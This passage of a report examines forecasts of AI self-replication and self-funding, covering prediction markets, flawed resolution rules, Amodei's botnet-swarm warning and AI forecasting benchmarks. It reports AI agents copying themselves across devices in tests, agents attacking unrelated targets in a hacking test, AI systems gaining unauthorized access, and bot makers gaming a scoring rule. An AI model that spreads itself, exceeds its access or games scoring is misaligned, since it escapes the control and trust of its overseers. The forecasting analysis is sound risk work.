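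For the 50-device event, a second forecaster might count attempts. Suppose there are two serious attempts a year from 2027 to 2029, each with an independent 5% chance of reaching 50 devices. The chance that at least one of the six succeeds is 26%, or 21% after allowing for an 80% chance that a success is reported in time. This is close to the first model's 25%, which would require a chance of about 6% per attempt. But the result depends heavily on the chance per attempt. Lowering it to 1% reduces the 21% to 5%, and raising it to 15% increases the 21% to 50%. Forecasters who disagree about the total can then debate the chance per attempt, using evidence on how quickly defenders find and remove the first few copies.

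## What forecasting platforms, experts and panels have predicted

People have also forecast self-funding and self-replication directly, on public platforms, in interviews and in surveys. A group of forecasters can draw on knowledge that a simple model leaves out, such as how criminals choose their tools or how quickly hosting companies act on complaints. But this works only if enough informed people take part, and very few have done so on these questions.

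### How Metaculus and Manifold produce a probability

On Metaculus, a forecasting site, users answer yes-or-no questions with a probability and date questions with a probability distribution. They earn points for accuracy and stake no money. The community prediction for a yes-or-no question is the median of users' latest forecasts, with extra weight on the most recent. For a date, the site averages the users' distributions and reports the median of the result. A single unusual forecast can shift that date by months if only three people have answered, but hardly changes it if a hundred have.

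Manifold is a prediction market that runs mainly on play money, called mana. A "Yes" share pays one mana if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.82 mana implies a probability of 82%. In the simplest such market, users trade with a program that holds *y* Yes shares and *n* No shares. The program keeps *y* × *n* constant and sets the price of a Yes share at *n*/(*y* + *n*).

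If the pool contains 1,000 Yes shares and 1,000 No shares, the price is 50%. When a user bets 1,000 mana on Yes, the program adds 1,000 shares of each kind to the pool, then gives the user Yes shares until 500 are left. The pool now has 2,000 No shares, and the price is 2,000/2,500, or 80%. Manifold gives new users 1,000 mana, so one of them could raise this market's forecast by 30 percentage points.

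### The questions on copying and earning

Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) stays open until 2065. The deadline for Metaculus' *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet* is the end of 2029, and Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* resolves by the same rules. The "ARC" in Metaculus' *Will ARC find that GPT-5 has autonomous replication capabilities?* (2023) is the group now called METR. Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?* and Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses autonomously self-replicating LLMs* are about attacks and have earlier deadlines.

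Forecasting questions about whether AI can earn money include Manifold's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading?* and a more ambitious one by Metaculus user Spirit59, *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, "Go make $1 million"?*

| Event | Platform and date of reading | People | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model capable of self-replication | Metaculus, 28 February 2025 | 2 | Median 5 November 2026 |
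| First model capable of self-replication | Metaculus, 14 November 2025 | 3 | 13 May 2026 |
| Self-replication onto 50 devices before 2030 | Metaculus, 19 January 2025 | 0 | None |
| Self-replication onto 50 devices before 2030 | Manifold, 7 April 2025 | 18 | 82% |
| ARC finds replication abilities in GPT-5 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 106 | 1.8% |
| AI spreads through malware before 2025 | Manifold, December 2024 | 105 | 12% |
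| Major attack using self-replicating language models before 2025 | Metaculus, December 2024 | 41 | 0.5% |
| AI earns $10,000 by 2026, starting with $100 | Manifold, 15 December 2025 | 52 | 11% |
| AI makes $1 million from $100,000 before 2030 | Spirit59 on Metaculus, October 2024 | 57 | 13% |

Two forecasters together gave a 50% probability that the first self-replicating model would appear between December 2025 and October 2027. By the time a third had joined, the estimate had moved almost six months earlier, to the month when Palisade published its working copies, though that may be a coincidence. The Fudan team had already reported successful copying in March 2025, eight months before the later forecast was recorded, so the three forecasters evidently had a stricter standard for replication in mind.

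The 82% is even weaker evidence of what informed people think. Manifold's price was also 82% on 31 January 2025, when the market had 17 traders. Over the next nine weeks, one more trader joined and total trading volume rose by 5 mana, to 2,415. The Fudan result came out in that period, but the price did not change.

An estimate of 82% is also hard to reach by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. In the worked example for a similar event, the chance of capability was 90% and the chance of a report was 80%, so the total could not exceed 72% even if an attempt and its survival were both certain. To reach 82%, the four steps must have an average probability of about 95%.

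On average, 106 forecasters gave a 1.8% chance that ARC would find GPT-5 able to replicate itself. This low estimate was probably right, since GPT-5 did not produce a working copy in any of 47 runs in Palisade's tests. But the forecast covers only one model and one evaluator, and it does not help predict when later models will have the ability.

The $10,000 market is the closest to a forecast of self-funding. At a dollar an hour, $10,000 would keep an agent running for nearly 14 months. The agent had to start with an internet connection and no more than $100, follow an instruction as vague as "go and earn money", and avoid trading and gambling. The market's price of 11%, with 17 days left before the deadline, was probably too high. Four months later, Qu and colleagues had found only limited evidence of agents supporting themselves, so it is unlikely that one had met these conditions in time.

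Making $1 million from $100,000 within months is a much harder test than self-funding, and most human businesses that support their owners would fail it. A similar market, Manifold's *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln*, allowed 12 months and set a deadline of August 2026. It let the AI hire people, as long as the AI made the final decisions.

The two questions on attacks before 2025 had forecasts of 12% and 0.5% in the same month. Some of that gap comes from the wording, since Metaculus required a "major" attack, whereas Manifold required only a chain of three computers. A trader also questioned the date in Manifold's title, so some people may have been forecasting for a later deadline. Manifold resolved its market as No.

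Newer markets have not attracted more traders. In June 2026, Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of prediction markets, showed a 7% chance, in a market with 15 traders, that a trading agent called Terminator2 would move itself off its own cloud server before 2027. The same listing showed seven traders in a market on economically self-sufficient agents.

### Few forecasters and distant payoffs

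Questions about AI do attract forecasters, and 393 took part in Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025). Metaculus has also run a series on agents' replication abilities with a student group at Harvard, according to *How capable will top AI models be in 2025?* But a question about a product launch has the advantage that everybody will know when the launch has happened, and forecasters get their scores within months.

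Traders have little reason to correct a small error in this market's price, because they would have to wait until 2030 to be paid. Suppose a trader believes the true chance of spread to 50 devices is 75% and the market price is 82%. For every 18 mana she stakes on No, she expects 25 back, a gain of 39%. Over almost five years, that's about 7% a year, and she could earn more on a market that closes next month.

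Traders who bet on No also cannot be paid before 2030, whereas a bet on Yes pays as soon as the event happens. This difference may keep the price somewhat above the probability traders actually assign to the event.

People who bet correctly on an AI catastrophe might never collect their winnings. *AI Doom Markets*, a list of prediction markets on such catastrophes, notes that many have little money in them. The list includes a market on whether markets would resolve correctly if AI wiped out humanity.

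Manifold states that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. That average covers many markets, and a single market with 18 traders that does not resolve until 2030 could easily be much less accurate.

### What the 50-device rules leave out

The question about the open internet resolves as Yes if, according to credible sources, a system based on a language model or similar AI model replicates itself onto 50 or more devices before 1 January 2030. Replication through an accident or a deliberate release counts, but several important kinds of replication would not count.

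#### Fifty devices

The rules count devices, which is a poor measure of how many working copies exist. In Anthropic's demonstration, one copy of Gemma4-26B needed 15 television boxes, so 50 boxes would hold only three complete copies. Forty copies on 40 GPU servers would have far more computing power but would fall short of the threshold.

The system also has to replicate "itself". A strict judge would not count Claude Opus 4.6 installing a Qwen agent, or GLM-5.2 installing Llama on a row of devices, because neither model copied itself. The owners of the machines would have the same problem whichever model was installed.

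#### No continued human control

A system can count even if a victim clicks on a link or the copies send data back to the person who released them, but not if it needs an intentional signal from its operator to keep replicating. If a criminal approved each batch of targets, the question would therefore resolve No, even if the agents did all the technical work. Investigators who find a copy on an infected machine may not be able to tell whether anyone was sending such signals.

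#### A copy that itself copied

At least one copy must have been live and have replicated in turn. This sensibly rules out 50 dormant files, but it also rules out one agent that sets up 50 working agents that don't copy themselves, even though those 50 could do a lot of harm.

In another respect the condition is easy to meet. It would be met if an agent made 49 copies and one of those made a single copy before they all stopped. To replace its losses, a population needs each copy to make about one more on average, but those 49 would have made only one in total.

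#### Ten devices with a different owner

If one company owns 41 of exactly 50 devices, the event does not count, because at least ten must belong to somebody else. This condition excludes most laboratory experiments. A prototype like the worm that Clark describes would not qualify if the researchers owned every machine it infected. The condition also excludes an AI that spreads through ten thousand servers in its own developer's data centre, even though that would be an extremely serious loss of control. An agent that legitimately rented 50 servers from a single hosting company would not qualify either.

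An AI system can also carry out serious attacks without copying itself. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* described a criminal system that finds software flaws, writes attacks on them and launches them without supervision. Investigators found it on a single staging server, from which it could attack hundreds of organisations without affecting how the 50-device question resolves.

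The rules also set no deadline for the credible report. An outbreak in December 2029 might not be discovered until 2030. Anthropic, for example, took about seven months to find an incident in its own records.

### Writing a better set of questions

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with vague expert predictions by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Waiting doesn't help if the event is human extinction, so a new project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, also covers smaller losses, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which people can observe and learn from.

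The ladder of milestones allows something similar for self-funding and self-replication. The table gives one possible question, with illustrative numbers, for each of four milestones.

| Milestone | Question | Judge | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy on another machine, in a test | By the end of 2027, will an agent copy its own weights and scaffolding onto a machine with ordinary security, and that copy onto a third, in at least half of 50 trials? | The UK AI Security Institute, in a published report | METR |
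| Rented computing paid for from earnings | By the end of 2028, will an agent's income from customers cover all its costs for 90 days in a row? | An accounting firm named in the question | Three named reviewers who can see the accounts |
| A population that replaces its losses | By the end of 2029, will at least 20 copies start as many new ones as they lose over 60 days, while hosts try to remove them? | A security research group named in the question | Three named reviewers |
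| Spread in the wild | By the end of 2029, will 50 working copies run for a week on machines belonging to at least ten owners who did not agree to it? | The American or British national cybersecurity agency | Two security companies, each with its own evidence |

The question on earnings needs the most detailed rules. Only customers' payments should count as income, and costs should include human help at the going wage, even the owner's own hours. The $10,000 market shows why such rules are needed. It didn't require subtracting the cost of running the AI. Its rules barred direct human intervention, but when traders asked whether people could sign contracts for the AI and whether it could hire them, the reply was "Yes". Its creator also had to rule out theft and the use of a hundred agents to place sports bets.

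The judge named in a question might not be able to resolve it. The judge in the question about GPT-5 had changed its name before the model existed. Companies are even less dependable when they judge themselves. In Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, the answer depends on what OpenAI reports under its own safety framework, which the company has since begun to revise. In Manifold's *(AI virus) When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware*, the market's creator decides whether the evidence is "compelling (to me)". *Long list of AI questions* instead uses a "resolution council", which settles the questions with its best estimate. A question can name such a group as its fallback judge and state that nobody is scored if the group cannot decide by a certain date.

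A market's resolution rules can still be absurd or ambiguous. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would leave power, which also counted his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties". Read literally, that might include being stuck in a lift for half an hour. One option in OpenAI's risk market is "Before H1 2026", which could mean before January or before July 2026.

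Proving that an event happened can also be harder than making it happen. Commenters on a Manifold market about a profitable trading agent said the probability stayed below 95% because the profit and the agent's autonomy were both so hard to verify. A second question, about whether anyone will check, can separate doubts about verification from doubts about AI. Suppose forecasters give a 12% chance that an agent passes a 90-day audit by 2028, and a 40% chance that the accounting firm audits any agent by then. Together, these forecasts imply a 30% chance that an agent passes if the firm audits any (0.12/0.40 = 0.30). A reader who saw only the 12% could mistake doubts about the auditors for doubts about AI.

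Readers can also check the forecasts for a set of questions for consistency. The probability of an event cannot fall as its deadline moves later, and an outbreak on at least 50 devices cannot be more likely than one on at least ten. If published forecasts break these rules, someone can profit by correcting them, or at least point out the mistake.

Each question takes effort, and platforms have limited capacity. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that prediction markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of general-interest questions and that people exploit the resolution criteria. He expects AI forecasters to fill the gap. Metaculus now offers a tool called Autocast that will forecast any question a user types in, and Hanania demonstrates it in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*.

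### Dario Amodei's forecasts

In a 2024 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could become able to "replicate and survive in the wild" at any time from 2025 to 2028.

Amodei's forecast has held up fairly well. Agents copied working models from machine to machine in Palisade's tests in 2026, and his range of dates has two years left. But the forecast also involves survival, and no AI is known to have kept itself running in the wild. The forecast can't be scored, because Amodei gave a range of dates without a probability.

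Manifold's market *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates* covered the first year of the range Amodei gave. It would have resolved as Yes if Amodei himself announced that AI had reached the level he speculated about. One trader said this rule was the only reason not to bet the price down to zero.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked devices, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would date the capability to between March and September 2027. Such a botnet wouldn't require self-replication, since agents on a few servers can control hijacked devices without copying themselves onto them.

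His argument starts from the July attack on Hugging Face. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes him as saying that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. He thinks a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could have caused a catastrophe. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows about threefold in six months and eightfold in a year. He also pointed out that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so one company's carelessness could not explain them.

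Some security specialists largely agree with him about the damage. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel, who thinks swarms could already cause many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti argued that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed would be dangerous.

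Others doubt that anything could take over the whole internet. Numa Dhamani of iVerify told Sabin that it would be nearly impossible and very expensive, because the internet combines so many different networks and technologies. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called the malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei had not shown how the idea would lead to the outcome. Sabin added that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were in a hacking test with their safety classifiers turned off.

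Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, called a swarm's dependence on AI models a leash that no botnet has had before. An ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run. If a swarm uses a commercial model, the company can cut it off, and if it uses an open-weight model, somebody has to pay for the computing.

Computing costs may not limit self-replicating AI agents much if they can use stolen accounts. According to TechRadar, criminals in 2026 stole access to companies' cloud and AI accounts and ran up bills of more than $100,000 a day. At a dollar an hour per agent, that would keep about 4,000 agents running. But the victims noticed, and in the worst cases they lost $1 million before they cleaned up, which is about ten days of use at that rate. Stolen accounts could therefore launch thousands of agents, but keeping them running would require a steady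 supply of new accounts.

Anthropic's October study of household devices addressed the same objection and also projected that small models could replicate by the end of the year. Geo News (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the study an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was troubled by the idea of a worm that could improvise. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said it was reasonable to consider the scenario but wrong to treat it as a prediction, because nobody yet knows how likely it is.

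The two sides are partly arguing about different events, so Madduluri's prediction of billions of dollars in damage and Dhamani's view that a takeover is nearly impossible could both be correct. Amodei's forecast would be much easier to judge if he had given a number of devices, a duration and a probability.

Forecasters' motives are also hard to assess. Harford says predictions can attract attention or build a reputation, and gives the example of Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who heavily advertised the forecasts that came true. A frightening forecast advertises the power of Anthropic's products, but Amodei used his to argue for slower development. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) reports that he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's.

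People outside the company have made similar forecasts. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in November that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz considers a loss of control in 2027 realistic but unlikely, and thinks some people are now overreacting to recent evidence.

### Cotra against Timothy B. Lee

Forecasts of self-sufficient AI, the most demanding milestone, vary much more. In her debate with Lee, Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. If the yearly chance were constant, Cotra's 50% within ten years would imply about 75% within twenty.

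Lee's main argument is that machines spread slowly through the physical world. Six years before the debate, he watched small wheeled robots from a company called Starship deliver lunches on a university campus. They worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't. He expects that even after somebody builds a humanoid robot with all the necessary skills, it will take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap, durable and easy to repair. He also doubts that AI systems would have enough knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

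Cotra replies that companies already build thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and she suspects that their main weakness is poor software. If so, better AI would make the existing robots useful. Because chips are so profitable, she expects developers to train AI on the unwritten knowledge of factory workers. She also expects future systems to be better at working out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. She thinks it is also possible that very capable AI could do without humanoid robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

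The timing depends heavily on how many robots are needed. If factories make 10,000 this year and double their output every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years. That could be enough for Cotra, who speaks of millions of robots. Reaching Lee's 100 million would take a little over 13 years, and a billion between 16 and 17. These totals assume that no robot wears out, but Lee's main complaint is that robots break down too soon.

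Cotra and Lee would both change their minds based on how many humanoid robots companies make, how well the robots work and what they cost to keep running. Cotra would move her date later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, and Lee would move his earlier if production took off, even if the robots were clumsy. Cotra would also count any automation of chip factories and power plants as progress, but Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of a job and leave people the rest. A question on humanoid robot sales in 2029 would therefore test their disagreement better than one on how automated chip factories have become.

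Nothing in this argument should delay a forecast of self-funding, since an agent that rents its computers does not need robots at all.

### How well people have forecast AI

The best-looking result on Metaculus is less impressive than it seems, because forecasters could update their predictions until the release, when the launch was already close. In *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), the final median from 113 forecasters was 12 August 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Over the question's whole life, the community's baseline score was 11.6, where a forecaster who spreads the probability evenly over the allowed dates scores zero.

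An earlier forecast is a better test of foresight. In the second half of 2025, 16 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median release date of March 2027 for GPT-6, with the middle half of their probability between late September 2026 and December 2027. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, before that range began.

Expert panels have also underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance, and AI experts about 9%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. In 2026, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

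The panel forecast closest to self-replication comes from a survey that the institute ran with GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters in each round when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an "elite exploit" within three months. Elite exploits are attacks on widely used software that spread without any action by a user. The median expert forecast was 2031 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2029.

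The survey ended in January 2026. Models have since become much better at developing such attacks, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They don't think AI has met the threshold, because nobody has publicly released a model as capable as Claude Mythos without strong safeguards. The survey concerns worms that people write with AI's help. These worms might contain no AI, in which case their spread would not count as AI self-replication.

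Their report is more useful for estimating whether anyone would try. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Attacks on that scale later became too difficult for most individuals, and states carried out the recent major ones. Halstead and Righetti expect that many people would launch such attacks if AI made them easy again. That supports a high value for the "released or attempted" step in the worked example, at least for deliberate releases.

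Forecasts of harmful events have sometimes been too high. In Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs*, the community prediction from 32 forecasters was a 35% chance of an attack before 30 September 2024, but the question resolved as No. As of mid-November 2026, AI-driven worms existed only as experiments, according to TecnoAndroid's *Worm AI, i test mostrano malware che si adattano come un polpo*.

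But at least one case goes in the other direction. In April 2025, Manifold's market *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* stood at 88%, with 40 traders, for this happening before 2033. The breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 appear to fit that description, more than six years before the deadline.

These are too few cases to measure a bias precisely, and several reflect the same two years of rapid progress. They still justify moving human forecasts of AI abilities somewhat earlier, but they give much less reason to move forecasts of spread in the wild by the same amount, because spread also depends on what attackers choose to do and how quickly defenders respond.

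## How accurate AI-generated forecasts are

Few people forecast self-replication, but an AI system can cheaply produce a probability for any question. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a forecast from superforecasters, people selected for exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. The company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast and takes ten minutes. In 2026, the best AI systems roughly matched top human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. It is much less certain that they are as good on questions about unprecedented events that may stay open until 2030.

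### How an AI forecasting system works

Most systems run a general language model, such as GPT or Claude, through a fixed series of steps. Metaculus runs 65 simple bots that use the same instructions with different models, and describes the steps in its report on a spring 2026 tournament.

A program searches the news and summarises what it finds. It then gives the model the question, some background, the resolution criteria, the summary and today's date. The instructions tell the model to write down how much time is left, what the outcome will be if nothing changes, one way the answer could turn out to be No and one way it could turn out to be Yes. They also note that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. The model then gives a probability. The program repeats this five times and combines the answers.

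Suppose the five runs on the 50-device question give 8%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 45%. The mean is 20% and the median is 15%. If the model misread the rules in the run that gave 45%, the median is the better summary because that run has little effect on it.

Combining runs reduces only the errors that differ between them. If five runs each have an independent random error of about 10 percentage points, their average has an error of about 4.5 points. But if all five are 10 points too high because the news summary left something out, the average is still 10 points too high. Developers therefore often mix models from several companies. The highest-placed bot with public code in the spring tournament takes the median of several models' forecasts, and it includes xAI's Grok because Grok's forecasts tend to differ from the others'.

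Some developers also adjust the combined forecast, commonly by converting it to log-odds, multiplying by a constant and converting it back. With a constant of 1.5, a forecast of 15% becomes 7%, and with a constant of 0.8 it becomes 20%. The developer chooses the constant that would have given the best scores on past questions. Bot makers whom Metaculus surveyed disagreed about whether the adjustment helps. There are no past outcomes on self-replication, so the developer has to use a constant chosen from questions on other subjects.

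Most of the extra work in more elaborate systems is research. Cassi AI's system, which leads one of the rankings below, breaks the question into smaller ones, writes its own search queries and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning before the system produces a final forecast. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the company Preseen says its agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He writes that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

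It is hard to tell which parts of these systems matter most. Metaculus gave eleven bots the same model and different ways of searching, and found no clear winner. Letting the model reason for longer seems to help. The version that reasoned longer won in all eight pairs Metaculus compared, though every pair was tested on the same questions.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from databases. One asked whether there would be more riots in the Philippines over 30 days than in an average 30-day period of the previous year. The other half are "market questions", which come from platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

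Forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty. The adjustment reduces the penalty for a bad forecast on a hard question and the credit for a good forecast on an easy one.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported an adjusted score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that linear trend continued, they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

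The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026, four months ahead of the central date, that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the other systems, the figures were 14% to 16%. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but do not prove it, because a test of this size can easily miss a small difference.

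The projected date has therefore held up well, but the comparison has since changed. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated from models with basic instructions and no access to news, while the systems that caught up could use search, extra training and combinations of models. The superforecasters made their predictions only once, in July 2024, and the institute compares them with current systems using a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares this to a race that one side left two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute lists the same weakness as a caveat. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would allow a much more direct comparison.

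#### How much of the score comes from the market price

The institute considers market questions the better test of judgment because many concern one-off events. However, systems in the main ranking receive the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 had mostly copied this price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

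*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used 423,396 resolved forecasts to work out the value of copying. The table gives scores on the Brier Index, which ForecastBench calculates as 100 × (1 − √*s*), where *s* is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. Higher scores are better, and a perfect forecaster would score 100.

| Forecaster, on market questions in August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Answering 50% every time | 50 |
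| ForecastBench's basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without a market price or any means of searching, the basic models did little better than always answering 50%. They improved enormously when given the price, but simply repeating it would have been more accurate. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none could be shown to be more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Each would have been significantly more accurate than the market if tested alone, and other people had singled out both before Dominus did the analysis, so both probably add information that the price lacks.

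The index is a poor guide to progress over time because only scores from the same day are comparable. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gave superforecasters a lead of 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. The superforecasters' score fell to 75.6 by August, although their forecasts had not changed, because the institute calculates the index from the whole pool of questions, which had become harder.

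Copying a market's price works well when many informed people trade on the question. So few people have traded on the 50-device question that Manifold's 82% is weak evidence, and an AI forecaster that relies on such a price will repeat its errors. A user can check whether a forecast depends on market prices by asking for it twice, once with all the prices removed.

### Metaculus tournaments against professional forecasters

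Metaculus compares bots with its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their records on the site and for how clearly they explain their reasoning. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, and a team of ten Pros answered 99 of them. The bots had an hour and a half to answer each question, while the Pros had three days and could discuss it among themselves. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts.

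Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their scores on the questions that the Pros did not answer. The choice of questions matters because the top bot among 173 was probably lucky as well as good, and its luck should not carry over to a separate set. Metaculus then combined the forecasts within each team, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

For each question, the bots' score against the Pros is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the outcome that occurred. The score is zero if they were equally accurate, and −22 if the bots gave the outcome 40% and the Pros gave it 50%.

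| Tournament | Bots' average score against Pros | 95% interval | Probability bots gave to the outcome, relative to Pros |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% lower |
| January to April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 1% lower |

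The samples are small. According to Metaculus, the Pros answered 122 of the 402 questions put to bots in the last quarter of 2024, when the bot "team" was a single bot, and 96 of 348 in the second quarter of 2025. The apparent decline over the first four tournaments could be due to chance, since a constant true score of about −15 would fit all four intervals.

The improvement in 2026 is much less likely to be due to chance, because the last two intervals do not overlap. The latest interval is also less than half as wide as the one before, although the number of questions was similar. That means the bots' forecasts moved closer to the Pros' on individual questions as well as on average.

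The Pros still did slightly better on most measures. They outscored the bots on 64% of questions, and the bots stayed close only because they won by larger margins. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. The bots led by 3.5 points on numeric questions, but trailed by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and 5.0 on multiple-choice ones. Some bot makers had found a way to gain points on numeric questions without making their forecasts more accurate, by putting all their probability on whole numbers when the answer could not be a fraction. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it found them.

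Using the newest model is no longer enough to forecast well. The best of Metaculus's simple bots ranked 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Adding bots to a team also helps only up to a point. The top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, and larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined.

Forecasts of when AI would catch up with human forecasters depend on whether they cover a model with simple instructions or a full system. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected from its standard test of models that AI would pass its community by April and its Pros by the middle of 2027. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) added nine months of progress to allow for better software around the models, and put parity with the best professionals about six months away. It put ordinary models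 such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised systems.

### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants had forecast outcomes such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship's passengers.

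Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot for a couple of thousand dollars, in what he estimates was less than 150 hours. He beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. His success suggests that accurate forecasting on such questions no longer requires special data or a large team, though the evidence covers only one season.

The Cup is a looser test than the tournament against the Pros. Anyone can enter, but the best human forecasters might not. Entrants earn points for being closest to the right answer for longest, which favours software that can revise its forecasts at any hour. Telling the Future calls such results exhibition matches rather than strict contests. Preseen's system had already come third in the spring Cup, though, so the results are not a single fluke.

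Average scores over hundreds of questions are better evidence of forecasting skill than trading profits. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's AI made 6% from June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a prediction market, and that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Kalshi has so many traders that the most successful few will include people who took large risks and were lucky.

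### Why tests on past questions flatter AI systems

Waiting for questions to resolve is slow, so researchers often give an AI old questions and ask it to forecast as if it did not know the outcomes. Early claims that AI rivalled human forecasters came partly from such tests. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024), for example, tested a system on questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. Newer systems have made its scores obsolete, but the problems with its method still matter because startups still improve their systems by replaying past events.

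*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes faults in tests of language models' forecasting that could have let a model score well without being good at forecasting. These faults make the results hard to trust, although the paper does not prove that they inflated any particular result.

#### Leakage

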